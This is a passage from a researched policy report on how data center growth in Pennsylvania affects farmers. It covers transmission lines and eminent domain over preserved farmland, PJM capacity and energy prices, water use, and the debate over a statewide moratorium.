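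Bater wants the legislature to close this gap. The argument for doing so is that taxpayers paid for permanent protection and farmers gave up a lot of money to provide it. The main argument against a complete ban is that it would push lines onto unpreserved neighboring farms, or force long detours where preserved farms lie close together. Unlike a data center, a power line also leaves most of a farm in production. A reasonable compromise might be to let a utility cross preserved land only after showing that it has no practical alternative.

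### From a connection request to a tower in a field

The process starts when a developer asks the local utility to connect a site and estimates how much power it will need. Switchgear Magazine (2026) reported that Doug Grossman, who manages transmission siting at the utility PPL, said the company must serve everyone from households to large data centers and plans its lines independently of local approval timelines. PPL can therefore be choosing a route through farmland while a township is still deciding whether to allow the data center.

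The utility adds the expected demand to its forecasts, and PJM tests whether the grid could still cope if a major line or power plant failed. If it couldn't, PJM selects reinforcements, which may be far from the data center or in another state. When a line only connects one customer, the utility plans it, and PJM mainly checks that it won't cause problems elsewhere on the grid.

Next the utility picks a route. For its Sugarloaf line in Luzerne County, PPL Electric Utilities said in its *Sugarloaf Project Open House Boards* (2025) that it would study populated areas, waterways and wetlands, compare alternatives and choose the route with the least impact. Townships have little say at this stage because local zoning doesn't apply to transmission lines. The PUC decides whether the line is needed and safe, and whether the utility has minimized environmental damage given the alternatives.

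The utility usually tries to buy easements. If an owner refuses, it can ask the PUC for permission to use eminent domain. In April, PPL Electric Utilities (2026) applied to take part of one couple's land in Sugarloaf Township for a power line, asking the PUC to find that the service was "necessary or proper" for the public. PA Environment Daily's *Public Utility Commission Sets July 10 Telephonic Hearing On PPL Condemnation* (2026) reported that the line's proposed takings covered 30 properties. It is unclear how the PUC ruled. State law bars a utility from taking a house, or the yard within 100 meters of the house, for an overhead line, but it does not give fields the same protection.

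An owner who loses land this way is normally due the difference between the property's market value before and after the taking. If the two sides disagree on the amount, a panel of court-appointed viewers hears the evidence, and either side can then go to court. The owner keeps the title to land under a power line and still has to pay property tax on it.

### The Allenwood line

PPL's line would run about nine miles between Elimsport, in Lycoming County, and Allenwood, in Union County, to support what the utility called "new customer facilities", according to Columbia Gorge News. By Snoddy's account, PNK Group and a PPL representative acknowledged at an open house on 3 June that the line was for a single customer. Reuther (2026) reported in *PPL transmission project draws residents' questions* that PPL was considering five routes and had not chosen one.

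No one has published a count of the preserved farms at risk. Bater told the Center for Rural Pennsylvania that almost all of the farms that might be affected were preserved. Snoddy estimated that the possible routes could affect about 600 acres of preserved farmland in Gregg Township, and perhaps more than 1,000 acres including Washington Township.

Those figures describe the farms along the routes, but the line would occupy much less land. A right-of-way 150 feet wide covers about 18 acres per mile, so the nine-mile corridor would cover about 165 acres, some of which farmers could still plant. Snoddy expected the right-of-way and an access lane to take about five acres out of production on his 93-acre farm.

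Farmers also expect losses outside the right-of-way. Allen Dimarco, whose farm already has two transmission lines, said that planes, helicopters and drones generally won't spray crops within 150 feet of a line. Brett Taylor, a Washington Township supervisor who farms about 1,000 acres with a consortium, estimated that missed fungicide and fertilizer applications would likely cost $60,000 to $70,000 a year.

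Taylor's estimate looks high if pilots avoid only the land within 150 feet of the line. Three miles of line would put about 110 acres in that zone, so the loss would have to exceed $500 an acre to reach that figure, more than the state's average net cash farm income per acre. But Taylor said pilots had been unwilling to fly near high-voltage lines at all since a fatal helicopter crash several years ago. If they left whole fields unsprayed, the loss could be much larger than it would be on those 110 acres alone.

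The plan met particularly strong resistance because of Alvira, a community the federal government cleared for a TNT factory in 1942. Snoddy said the government took about 8,000 acres in the valley. Bater told the July hearing that families had expected to get the land back but never did, so many farmers already distrusted claims that a project was for the public good.

State senator Gene Yaw, who chairs the Center for Rural Pennsylvania's board and belongs to the Farm Bureau, was more dismissive of the comparison. He said PPL had raised eminent domain only because regulations required it, and he couldn't recall anyone using it in his district. He didn't think PPL intended to run a line across the middle of a farmer's field. But PPL was already seeking to use eminent domain for the Sugarloaf line, so the farmers near Allenwood had good reason to take that possibility seriously.

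The Williamsport Sun-Gazette also reported that Bater told the hearing the bureau's board had recently adopted a policy supporting a moratorium. The board had therefore changed its position by the end of July, about two months before the bureau published its paper. This timing makes it more likely that Allenwood influenced the decision.

The preferred route PPL announced in late October crosses no preserved farmland, and about two thirds of it crosses state and federal land, according to Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *PPL shifts power line route, but farmers remain concerned* (2026). This is close to what the farmers asked for in July, when Snoddy urged PPL to use existing rights-of-way across state game lands and federal prison property. The new route may cross some of Alvira's former farmland.

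The new route still crosses some farms that aren't preserved. PPL plans to use single steel poles 90 to 180 feet tall, which take up less ground than lattice towers and let farmers till right up to the base. It left soil compaction to be addressed in its agreements with individual landowners. PPL also said the route could change as it talked to landowners, so the route isn't yet guaranteed to avoid the preserved farms.

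The data center itself is also in some doubt. In October, Union County's commissioners ordered PNK to stop building a substation for its campus, except for work needed to protect the site. They had earlier refused to approve the substation because PNK hadn't supplied enough information, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *More details for Allenwood data center proposal surface* (2026). PNK had described it as an integral part of a larger development, so the commissioners said they couldn't judge it separately. Local governments can't zone a transmission line, but they may be able to delay the project it would serve.

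### Is a line for one customer a public use?

Snoddy called the Allenwood line PNK's "personal extension cord". Taylor similarly said PPL was involved because it was the only party with eminent domain powers. The farmers have some legal support. In 2016, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down a law that let private companies take land for underground gas storage, because the public must be the main beneficiary of a taking. But that case didn't involve a regulated utility with a duty to serve its customers, so it doesn't settle the question for PPL.

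PPL responds that data centers are customers like any other and that demand is growing quickly. It projects that its peak demand will more than triple by 2030, according to PBS's *Landowners and local communities fight back on AI driven expansion*. PPL also says its planned lines near Archbald would make service more reliable for households as well as supply several data center campuses. These arguments are harder to apply to the Allenwood line if it has only one user.

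Without eminent domain, any long line could be very hard to build. Suppose a route crosses 20 properties and each owner independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to sell an easement. The chance that all 20 agree is about 12%. The last owner to sign could also demand a huge price. Raising offers wouldn't always help, since Bater said most of the farmers near Allenwood told him they wouldn't accept a line for any amount of money.

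The holdout problem justifies eminent domain more easily for a line that serves a region than for one that serves a single new campus. A data center developer, unlike a town, can choose a site with better grid access before building. The PUC could consider this when deciding whether the Allenwood line is necessary, but it would have to weigh it against PPL's duty to serve a customer that has already chosen a site.

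### Can Pennsylvania refuse a regional line?

Barron Shaw, the York County Farm Bureau president who asked for a pause at the July hearing, has a preserved orchard that was once on the route the developer Transource proposed for a power line. He testified that opponents defeated the line and that the state can't refuse such lines, and each claim is partly right.

PJM selected the project, known as Project 9A, to relieve a grid bottleneck that was raising wholesale electricity prices in Maryland, Virginia and Washington, DC. But the line was also expected to raise wholesale prices in Pennsylvania, according to E&E News' *Federal appeals court leans toward transmission developer*. In a 2019 settlement, Transource agreed to use existing power line corridors for much of the York County section, a major concession to opponents there. The PUC rejected Transource's applications in 2021 because it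 found no need for the line. The state's Commonwealth Court upheld that decision, according to the Coalition to Protect Franklin County (2026), a group that opposed the project.

Transource then sued in federal court and won. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld that result on 5 September 2025 in *Transource Pennsylvania LLC v. Steven DeFrank*. Federal law overrides conflicting state decisions, and the federal government oversees PJM's regional planning. In a passage quoted by the law firm Rieders Travis, the court held that the PUC's refusal was an obstacle to federal objectives. The court didn't decide whether the refusal also discriminated against interstate commerce.

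Pennsylvania's attorney general asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case. *Pa. AG Has No Place In Grid Project Fight, High Court Told* (Goldberg, 2026) reported that the petition was about the office's attempt to intervene in the litigation. The justices declined to hear it on 8 June 2026, according to the docket for *Sunday v. Transource Pennsylvania, LLC* (2026). That doesn't mean they endorsed the Third Circuit's ruling, but the ruling remains binding on federal courts in Pennsylvania. It is unclear whether Transource will now build the line.

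The PUC therefore can't reject a line PJM has selected just because it thinks the region doesn't need it. It probably still has some power over the route and safety, since the dispute was about need. The ruling is much less helpful to PPL at Allenwood if, as the farmers say, the line connects only one customer, because the PUC could then find the line unnecessary without overruling a regional plan. No court appears to have ruled on that distinction yet.

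Supporters of regional planning think states shouldn't have a veto. *Transource Pennsylvania v DeFrank* (Embury, Levine and Norris, 2025) presents the case as a test of whether one state can block a project vital to a whole region. If each state could reject lines that mainly helped its neighbors, many useful lines would never get built. Farmers object that they could lose land to benefit customers in other states, and that their own state's regulators can't weigh that loss freely.

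This matters for other lines through Pennsylvania, including a proposed 765-kilovolt line to the Juniata substation in Perry County. Lines at that voltage, the highest in use on the American grid, can carry more than ten times as much power as a typical 230-kilovolt line, but they need a wider corridor, often about 200 feet, or 24 acres per mile. The proposal's current status is unclear, but if PJM has selected the line to meet a regional need, the PUC would have little room to dispute that need.

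In November, Fayette County residents spent nearly three hours testifying about another project, NextEra's MidAtlantic Resiliency Link. The PUC was considering whether to let NextEra operate as a public utility in the state, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Fayette residents voice concerns at MARL hearing* (2026). As a public utility, NextEra could seek eminent domain powers. A pause on data centers in Pennsylvania would do little to stop regional lines like this one, which also serve other states.

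### Would Senate Bill 225 pay farmers enough?

Senate Bill 225 would compensate owners for lost goodwill, the value a business gets from things like its reputation, location and loyal customers. Its sponsor, state senator Cris Dush, has applied the idea to farms whose owners have improved the soil over generations and to long-established restaurants (Pennsylvania Senate Republicans, *Dush Legislation Protecting Property Owners Against Eminent Domain Inflicted Loss of Goodwill*).

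An earlier version would have required owners to prove that the taking caused their loss and barred them from being paid twice for the same loss. The agency taking the land could also have disputed the claim. Dush modeled that version on a California law, according to Spotlight PA (2024).

Some of the losses near Allenwood are hard to classify as lost goodwill. A farm shop that has to move could lose regular customers, and its accounts might show how much they were worth. But a corn grower who can no longer spray from the air loses yield, while grain buyers still pay the same price per bushel. A good appraiser might already count that loss in the farm's lower market value after the taking. The bill would push utilities toward less damaging routes only if its definition of goodwill covered losses like the lost yield and farmers could prove the amounts.

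The Senate passed the bill on 10 June 2025, according to Plural Policy's *SB 225* (2025), but it was still awaiting a House floor vote in July 2026. It is unclear whether the House voted on it before the two-year session ended on 30 November. If it didn't, the bill has died and Dush would have to reintroduce it in 2027. The unanimous Senate vote did not guarantee passage. In late October, *Bipartisan bills set to fail as PA legislature wraps its session* (Caruso, Huangpu and White, 2026) reported that several measures with support from both parties were likely to fail.

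SB 225 wouldn't stop utilities from crossing preserved farms, and it isn't mainly about how to value them. A preserved farm usually sells for less because nobody can develop it, so a utility might find it cheaper to cross than the farm next door. Another Senate bill is meant to keep preservation from unfairly lowering the payment, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. It would also raise the maximum reimbursement for an owner's appraisal, legal and engineering fees from $4,000 to $6,500 per property, which still wouldn't cover much of the cost of a contested case.

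Other proposals would restrict the taking itself. In September, Dush and US representative Glenn Thompson promoted state and federal bills to protect private farmland from eminent domain, according to The Express' *Dush, Thompson introduce bills to protect farmers* (2026). Thompson's bill, the Not In My Barnyard Act, would have to pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, or he would need to reintroduce it.

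## Do data centers raise farmers' electricity bills or strain their water?

Data centers have raised electricity costs for Pennsylvania farmers, mostly by pushing up the price of reserving power plants for future years. But the data centers responsible are spread across PJM's territory, so a pause in Pennsylvania alone would do little to reduce those costs. The statewide effect on water looks small so far, though a large campus that used evaporative cooling and local groundwater could seriously affect neighboring wells.

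### What makes up a wholesale power bill

A farmer's electricity bill covers the local utility's poles and wires as well as the power itself. The power comes from the wholesale market, where its cost has three main parts. Energy is the electricity that plants generate hour by hour. Capacity is what plants earn for promising to be available in a future year. Transmission pays for the high-voltage grid. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), from the company that serves as PJM's independent market monitor, gives these average costs per megawatt-hour for January to July:

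| Part | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $51.51 | $75.47 | $23.96 |
| Capacity | $8.11 | $19.34 | $11.23 |
| Transmission | $18.24 | $19.38 | $1.14 |
| Other | $1.71 | $2.34 | $0.63 |
| Total | $79.57 | $116.53 | $36.96 |

Energy made up about two thirds of the increase, and capacity made up most of the rest. For a farm that uses 100,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a plausible amount for a dairy with around 100 cows, the full increase would add about $3,700 a year. Most farms will see their bills rise gradually, because their suppliers buy much of the power ahead of time at fixed prices.

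### How a little more demand can raise everyone's energy price

PJM accepts power plants' offers, starting with the cheapest, until it has met demand. It then pays every plant it accepted the price of the last offer it needed. Suppose one plant offers 100 megawatts at $30 per megawatt-hour, a second offers 100 at $50, and a third offers 50 at $200. When demand is 190 megawatts, PJM needs only the first two plants, and the price is $50. If demand rises to 210 megawatts, PJM also needs 10 megawatts from the third plant, and the price for everyone becomes $200.

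Demand has risen by 11%, but the cost of an hour's power has risen from $9,500 to $42,000. Even the plant that offered its power at $30 now earns $200. Paying every plant the same price lets owners offer their power at what it costs to produce, without guessing what others will ask. PJM has hundreds of plants, so the price usually rises in much smaller steps, but the steps get larger on very hot afternoons and very cold mornings. Data centers run around the clock, so they add to demand in those hours too.

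It's hard to tell how much of the recent rise in energy prices data centers caused. Fuel accounted for 58.5% of the rise in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). In the first half of 2026, fuel accounted for 35% of the increase and penalty prices for another 45%. These penalty prices, $2,000 per megawatt-hour by default, can apply when a power line is overloaded and no plant can relieve it. Many of them came during a January storm, and Monitoring Analytics thinks PJM often triggers them wrongly by lowering the limits on its lines. Data centers may have contributed, since lines in northern Virginia's "Data Center Alley" were overloaded for several hours on 26 May.

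At the July hearing, Barron Shaw of the York County Farm Bureau quoted energy prices per kilowatt-hour that were really per megawatt-hour, making them a thousand times too high. Running a one-kilowatt hair dryer for an hour costs 20 cents at $200 per megawatt-hour, but would cost $200 at $200 per kilowatt-hour.

Shaw's testimony also included a price map from July, when energy averaged $86.90 per megawatt-hour, or about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. PJM (2026) counted 41 five-minute intervals of shortage pricing that month, less than three and a half hours, so a map of one moment can show prices far above the monthly average. Shaw was still right that power had become much more expensive.

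### The capacity auction

To secure capacity, PJM forecasts the highest demand in a future year, adds a reserve, and holds an auction to get commitments from enough power plants. Prices are in dollars per megawatt per day, and each delivery year starts in June. The prices and totals below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The data center figures come from the market monitor, as given in Monitoring Analytics (2025, 2026) and Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

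| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Auction total | Part due to data centers | Yearly cost for a 50-kilowatt farm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | no estimate here | $528 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) | $4,926 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) | $6,007 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) | $6,085 |
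| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) | $5,931 |

The last column shows what a dairy farm with a peak demand of 50 kilowatts (0.05 megawatts) would pay per year, calculated as peak demand in megawatts times the price times 365 days. For the latest auction, that is 0.05 × $325 × 365, or $5,931. The increase since 2024/25 is about $5,400 a year, or roughly 8% of the average Pennsylvania farm's net cash income.

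This estimate is probably too high. The charge usually depends on the farm's demand during the few hours when the whole grid is busiest, mostly on summer afternoons, and a dairy may do much of its milking outside those hours. An energy company strategist quoted by Utility Dive expected a 10-megawatt industrial customer's capacity charge to rise from about $6,000 a month in 2024 to about $70,000 in 2028, while the formula above would give nearly $99,000. Scaling the farm's bill down by the same proportion gives about $4,200.

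By one estimate, data centers are responsible for 38% of that $5,931, or about $2,300 a year. The monitor's finding that data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to wholesale costs in early 2026 through the capacity market gives a lower estimate of about $1,000 a year for a farm using 100,000 kilowatt-hours. A reasonable range for this farm is therefore $1,000 to $2,300 a year, not counting any effect on energy or transmission costs, which the $10.48 leaves out (Utility Dive, 2026).

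The monitor gets its figures by estimating what each auction would have cost without data centers, both those already running and those in PJM's forecast. Some of the forecast data centers may never open, so farmers can end up paying for power plants to serve a campus that nobody builds. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* that in November, state consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast. They said going ahead could cost consumers billions unnecessarily.

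### What the price cap hides

A price cap now limits how much any extra demand can add to the bill, so the fall in the data center share in the table from 63% to 38% doesn't mean data centers matter less than they did. The cap grew out of an agreement with Governor Shapiro. PJM has had it since the 2026/27 auction, and all three auctions held under it have hit it. In the latest auction the cap was $325 and the floor was $175.

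PJM estimates that the latest price would have been $554.72 without the cap and floor, which would have added $13.3 billion to the total. The 50-kilowatt farm would have paid about $10,100. The monitor estimated that the cap saved $13.1 billion in the two earlier capped auctions, according to Utility Dive. But PJM points out that a cap can discourage investment in the new plants that would eventually bring prices down.

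The cap also makes it harder for a Pennsylvania pause to lower bills. The latest auction ended 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM wanted. Removing a few hundred megawatts of planned Pennsylvania campuses from the forecast would still have left it thousands of megawatts short, with the price at the cap. The price was the same across PJM's territory, so a campus in Virginia or Ohio can raise a Pennsylvania farmer's bill as much as one in the next township. PJM expects data center demand to grow by as much as 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). A pause would help more if several states adopted one, or if the cap ended and the shortage had shrunk.

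### Other explanations for higher prices

The rise to today's price looks especially large when measured from 2024/25, because that year's price was the lowest in PJM's table, which starts in 2018/19. In 2018/19, before the AI boom, capacity cost $164.77. The latest price is about double that, though the two aren't strictly comparable because PJM has since changed how it measures capacity.

Supply has also tightened. Evan Vaughn, who runs a renewable energy trade group, told legislators that old plants were retiring faster than new ones were opening, according to KYW Newsradio's *Pennsylvania lawmakers hear 4 hours of testimony from energy providers, consumer advocates*. The latest auction attracted only 525 megawatts of new and expanded generation. In its report on the previous auction, PJM blamed its shortfall on both data centers and "global supply chain friction".

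For the 2025/26 auction, PJM changed how it estimates what each plant can reliably deliver at times of greatest risk. Offers from power plants and from customers willing to cut their use fell by about 13,000 megawatts, and the price rose ninefold. Part of that drop came from the new estimates rather than from a loss of physical capacity. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis argues that PJM's auction design is mostly to blame and that modeling errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. *The capacity market crisis is a design problem* (Greene and Willey, 2026) blames a market that has come to depend too much on short-term prices.

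These explanations don't rule out the monitor's. In the three-plant example, the price would return to $50 with either 10 megawatts less demand or 10 megawatts more cheap supply, so an analyst could attribute the full increase to the extra demand or to the lack of cheap supply. The same applies to PJM, so the shares that different studies assign to different causes can add up to more than 100%. The American Public Power Association reported that the monitor once called the tight market "almost entirely the result of large load additions from data centers". The monitor's own dollar estimates, and its statement in August that data centers didn't cause all of the increase, support a more modest claim.

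The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market advocacy group, says by contrast that data centers aren't straining the grid because they used 1% of Pennsylvania's electricity in 2025. That number is plausible as a share of what the state generates, since the ten largest operating campuses would use a little over 1% of it at full power. But Pennsylvania exports a lot of its power, so data centers' share of what the state consumes is higher. More importantly, capacity prices depend on demand across PJM, including expected future demand.

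The group also says bills are rising largely because PJM's rules prohibit utilities from building and owning power plants. PJM has no such general rule, and Virginia's largest utility owns plants within PJM's territory. Pennsylvania's own restructuring law, passed in the 1990s, separated its utilities from power generation.

### Who pays for a new line

Customers pay for most transmission lines through their rates, over several decades. PJM spreads part of the cost of the largest regional lines across its whole territory and assigns the rest to the areas that benefit. When a utility plans a line for local needs, customers in its area usually pay for it. When a line or substation serves a single customer, the utility may charge that customer directly, but it can sometimes add part of the cost to everyone's rates.

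A farm's share of a transmission line's cost depends heavily on how widely PJM spreads it. Suppose a line costs customers $60 million a year. If PJM spread that across all the electricity its territory used in 2025, the charge would be about 7 cents per megawatt-hour, or $7 a year for the farm using 100,000 kilowatt-hours. If only the customers of a utility that delivers 40 million megawatt-hours paid for the line, the charge would be $1.50 per megawatt-hour, or $150 a year for the farm.

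Transmission costs per megawatt-hour rose only 6% in early 2026, but many of the lines planned for data centers haven't been built yet. Darryl Lawrence, Pennsylvania's consumer advocate, told legislators that existing customers would bear most of the cost of some proposed grid improvements, according to The Allegheny Front. He wants data centers to pay all the costs they cause. Some legislators worry that this would drive data centers away, CBS News reported. At the hearing where Lawrence spoke, PUC chair Stephen DeFrank pointed to inflation, supply chain problems and obstacles to building power plants as further reasons for higher bills.

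A big new customer can also lower other people's rates. Suppose a local grid costs $10 million a year and delivers a million megawatt-hours, an average of $10 each. If a data center adds 250,000 megawatt-hours and the grid has enough spare capacity to deliver them at no extra cost, the average falls to $8. If serving the data center adds more than $2.5 million a year in costs, the average rises above $10 and existing customers pay more, unless the data center covers the difference.

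Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states with faster growth in electricity demand had tended to see smaller increases in retail prices, or decreases, over the previous several years. But their data ended in 2024, before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect. The finding is good evidence that data centers can share the cost of a grid with spare capacity, but weaker evidence about their effect on prices in a region that is short of power plants.

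### The PUC's model tariff

A tariff is a utility's official list of prices and terms. In November 2025, the PUC proposed a model tariff for large loads, aimed at new customers with demand of at least 50 megawatts, or 100 megawatts in aggregate. It would have them contribute to the cost of the equipment they need, provide financial security, and sign contracts with minimum payments.

The minimum payments protect other customers if a developer requests more power than it ends up using. If a utility builds for a 500-megawatt campus and the campus uses only 200, a high enough minimum bill makes the developer pay for the unused equipment. Otherwise, farmers and other customers may have to pay for it.

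The model doesn't bind utilities. Each utility can propose its own version, and only the tariff the PUC approves for that utility has legal force. A farmer's protection could therefore depend on which utility serves the nearby data center.

Even a strict tariff can't change PJM's capacity price, because the federal government regulates the wholesale market. In March, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules. He wants data centers to contract for their own generation or buy their capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Shapiro also wants developers to supply their own power or pay for it. The Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate (2026) has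 backed Monitoring Analytics' complaint to federal regulators, arguing that PJM already has the authority to control how large loads connect.

Separating the costs would help farmers more directly than a Pennsylvania pause because it would cover data centers in every PJM state, but it is proving difficult. PJM planned a special power purchase for the fall to cover its shortfall, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) only partly approved the plan because of concerns about who would pay. PJM then delayed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

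### Could farms lose power?

A shortage of power plants makes outages somewhat more likely. PJM aims for enough capacity that a shortage would force it to cut customers off only about once in ten years. Its last two auctions were the first to miss that standard across the whole territory, according to PJM (2026). For 2028/29 it has a reserve of 14.7% against a target of 20%. PJM says it may still be able to serve everyone, but with more risk.

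Even a short outage can badly hurt a farm. Dairy cows need milking on schedule, and their milk has to be cold within about two hours. Modern poultry houses depend on fans, and if the fans stop in summer, birds can start dying of heat within an hour. Many farms keep a generator for this reason. They mostly need it when a storm brings down a local line, and a pause on data centers would not prevent those outages.

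PJM could protect farms and homes by cutting power to data centers first, since many have their own backup generators. In May 2026, the US Department of Energy let PJM curtail data centers and other large users during a heat wave, according to Energy Central. But in October, FERC rejected PJM's plan to cut power to new data centers first, Gayed (2026) reported in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*. Unless another plan replaces it, farmers can't count on that protection in every emergency.

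### How much water a campus uses

A data center withdraws water from a river, a well or the public supply. It consumes the part that evaporates and returns the rest, usually as wastewater. A 100-megawatt campus cooled entirely by evaporation consumes about 960,000 gallons a day, and would withdraw about 1.3 million if it reused its cooling water until the minerals were four times as concentrated.

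Many campuses use much less. Amazon has reported a global average of about 0.15 liters per kilowatt-hour, which would be 95,000 gallons a day for a 100-megawatt campus. A closed-loop system cooled by outside air needs very little water after it is first filled. The table compares these amounts with what dairy cows drink, assuming 40 gallons a day per cow.

| Cooling for a 100-megawatt campus | Gallons a day | Equivalent in dairy cows |
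|---|---|---|
| All heat removed by evaporation | 960,000 | 24,000 |
| Amazon's reported average | 95,000 | 2,400 |
| Closed loop with dry coolers | close to zero | close to zero |

Pennsylvania has about 465,000 dairy cows, which drink around 19 million gallons of water a day. If developers built all eight gigawatt-scale campuses on Cleanview's list and cooled them entirely by evaporation, the campuses would consume about four times as much water as the cows drink. At Amazon's average rate of water use, they would consume less than half as much as the cows. A township can ask about the cooling system before it approves a campus.

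An annual average can obscure peak water use, though. A campus cooled by outside air for most of the year may switch to evaporative cooling in hot weather, when streams are low and livestock drink the most.

Dry cooling takes extra electricity, and generating it can also use water because many power plants evaporate water. The Susquehanna River Basin Commission, an interstate body that regulates water use, has approved the nuclear plant beside Amazon's Salem Township campus to consume up to 48 million gallons a day. That limit equals nearly 2 million gallons a day for every 100 megawatts the plant generates, about twice what the most water-intensive campus of that size would use on site. An existing plant would evaporate that water whoever bought its power, so the extra water use comes mainly from new plants or from old ones running more.

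### Is there really no strain on water?

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance says data centers accounted for 0.3% of Pennsylvania's water consumption in 2025. It cites estimates of data center water use from the Brookings Institution, a directory's count of data centers, and state totals from the US Geological Survey.

The statewide total behind the 0.3% figure looks much too big to be consumption. Brookings estimates that a typical data center uses 300,000 gallons a day, so the 78 operating data centers that Pew counted would use about 23 million. If that were 0.3% of the state's consumption, Pennsylvanians would be consuming nearly 8 billion gallons a day, or about 600 gallons per person. That is closer to what the state withdraws, mostly for power plants and other users that return much of it. The data centers' share of actual consumption could be several times higher than 0.3%. But 300,000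 gallons is probably too high for the many small facilities that a directory lists.

The group is probably right that data centers put little strain on water supplies statewide today. But few of the planned campuses are running yet, and a farmer's well depends on nearby groundwater. In much of Pennsylvania, about 12 inches of rain and snowmelt soak down to the groundwater in an average year. A campus pumping 960,000 gallons a day would use all the water that soaks into about 1,100 acres, which is more land than most campuses occupy. At 95,000 gallons a day, it would need only about 110 acres. Drought would increase both areas, as would covering the site with roofs and pavement.

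River basin commissions can catch some of these problems before construction. The Susquehanna commission reviews projects that withdraw at least 100,000 gallons a day or consume at least 20,000, both as 30-day averages. A campus with Amazon's average water use could fall just below the withdrawal threshold but would be well above the consumption threshold. The Delaware River Basin Commission generally reviews withdrawals of at least 100,000 gallons a day, or at least 10,000 for groundwater in a protected part of southeastern Pennsylvania. The commissions can require pumping tests and make a project stop taking water when a stream runs low.

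Most of western Pennsylvania drains into the Ohio River, whose interstate commission deals with water quality and doesn't review withdrawals in this way. Project Hummingbird in Greene County and the Homer City project are both in that basin. Large users there must still register their withdrawals with the state, but a farmer whose well ran low might have to prove in court that a data center was responsible. A requirement to test nearby wells before and during pumping would make this much easier to prove, and it wouldn't depend on a statewide pause.

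## What do opponents of a pause say, and what have pauses elsewhere done?

Marcellus Drilling News, the trade publication that disagreed with the Farm Bureau's paper in September, covers drilling in the Marcellus and Utica shales for subscribers. Those rock formations made Pennsylvania the country's second-largest gas producer. In the free opening of its response, the publication said the bureau was wrong on this issue and promised to explain why "politely", since friends can disagree, but the explanation is behind a paywall. It was harsher toward two Republican state senators who turned against data centers, in an article titled *2 PA GOP Senators Defect to the Dark Side of Anti-Data Center*.

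### Gas sales

Gas producers want data centers as customers because Pennsylvania has more gas than it can easily sell. Pipelines to other markets are often full and hard to extend, so the state's gas usually sells for less than the national price. Data centers need power around the clock, and gas plants built next to them can burn gas close to the wells. An October 2025 article in Marcellus Drilling News called natural gas the key to Pennsylvania's data center plans.

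Supplying one large data center campus with 1,000 megawatts of gas power all year could bring gas producers about $180 million in sales, at $3 per million British thermal units (Btu). An efficient gas plant burns about 7 million Btu per megawatt-hour, so the campus would need around 60 billion cubic feet of gas a year, a little under 1% of what Pennsylvania produces. State law entitles landowners who lease out their gas to a royalty of at least an eighth, so more than $20 million a year could go to landowners, some of them farmers, before any deductions their leases allow.

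Supporters of a pause cite the same gas demand as a reason for one. In a report released in March, they said natural gas supplies 40% of the energy data centers use, and a higher share in Pennsylvania, according to PA Environment Daily (2026). They warned of more pollution in a state that already ranks fourth for carbon dioxide emissions. PennFuture (2026), an environmental group, wants a statewide pause until legislators regulate data centers' locations and water use and require them to bring their own clean energy.

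Farmers could be on both sides of this argument. More demand for gas tends to raise its price, and fuel accounted for more than half of the rise in PJM's energy prices in 2025. A farmer with a gas lease might gain more from royalties than they lost on electricity, while a farmer without one would only pay the higher bill.

### The right to sell

A moratorium could also delay farmers who want to sell their land. Mervin Raudabaugh turned down $15.7 million for land worth about $2.1 million at the state's average farm price. If an owner wanted to accept a similar offer and the developer waited out a one-year pause, the owner would lose roughly $780,000 in interest at 5%. If the developer gave up, the owner would lose more than $13 million. Developers often hold land under option contracts, which let them buy at a fixed price until a set date, so a pause that outlasted the option could end the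 deal.

A halt on permits doesn't automatically stop land sales, and at least one seller in New York expected its deal to survive that state's pause. Plug Power, a hydrogen company, was selling land to Stream Data Centers at STAMP, an industrial park in Genesee County. Its chief executive said the $142 million sale would go ahead, with a final closing deadline in March (Ashley, 2026, *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers*). The buyer may have expected its project to escape the pause, or thought the land was worth holding for a year.

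Before it asked for a pause, the bureau had shown some openness to limits on whom owners could sell farmland to. In May, without endorsing the Republican proposal on farmland sales, its officials said they looked forward to seeing the final version, according to *PA GOP proposal targets farmland sales to data center developers*.

Property rights can also support a pause, because one farmer's sale can bring a power line across the land of neighbors who never agreed to sell. At the July hearing, Bater accepted that national security requires data centers but didn't want them to come "on the backs of the individual farmers." A pause protects some owners by restricting others, and courts would have to decide whether the restricted owners could demand compensation.

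### Jobs

Construction workers have the most immediate interest in avoiding a pause. In New York, the United Association, which represents plumbers and pipefitters, said the state's halt "kills good-paying union jobs" (WAMC, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026). Data centers need a lot of piping and wiring, and Amazon has promised thousands of temporary construction jobs in Pennsylvania. A pause might only postpone that work, but workers would still need income in the meantime. Letting the nine buildings already under construction continue would soften the effect at first.

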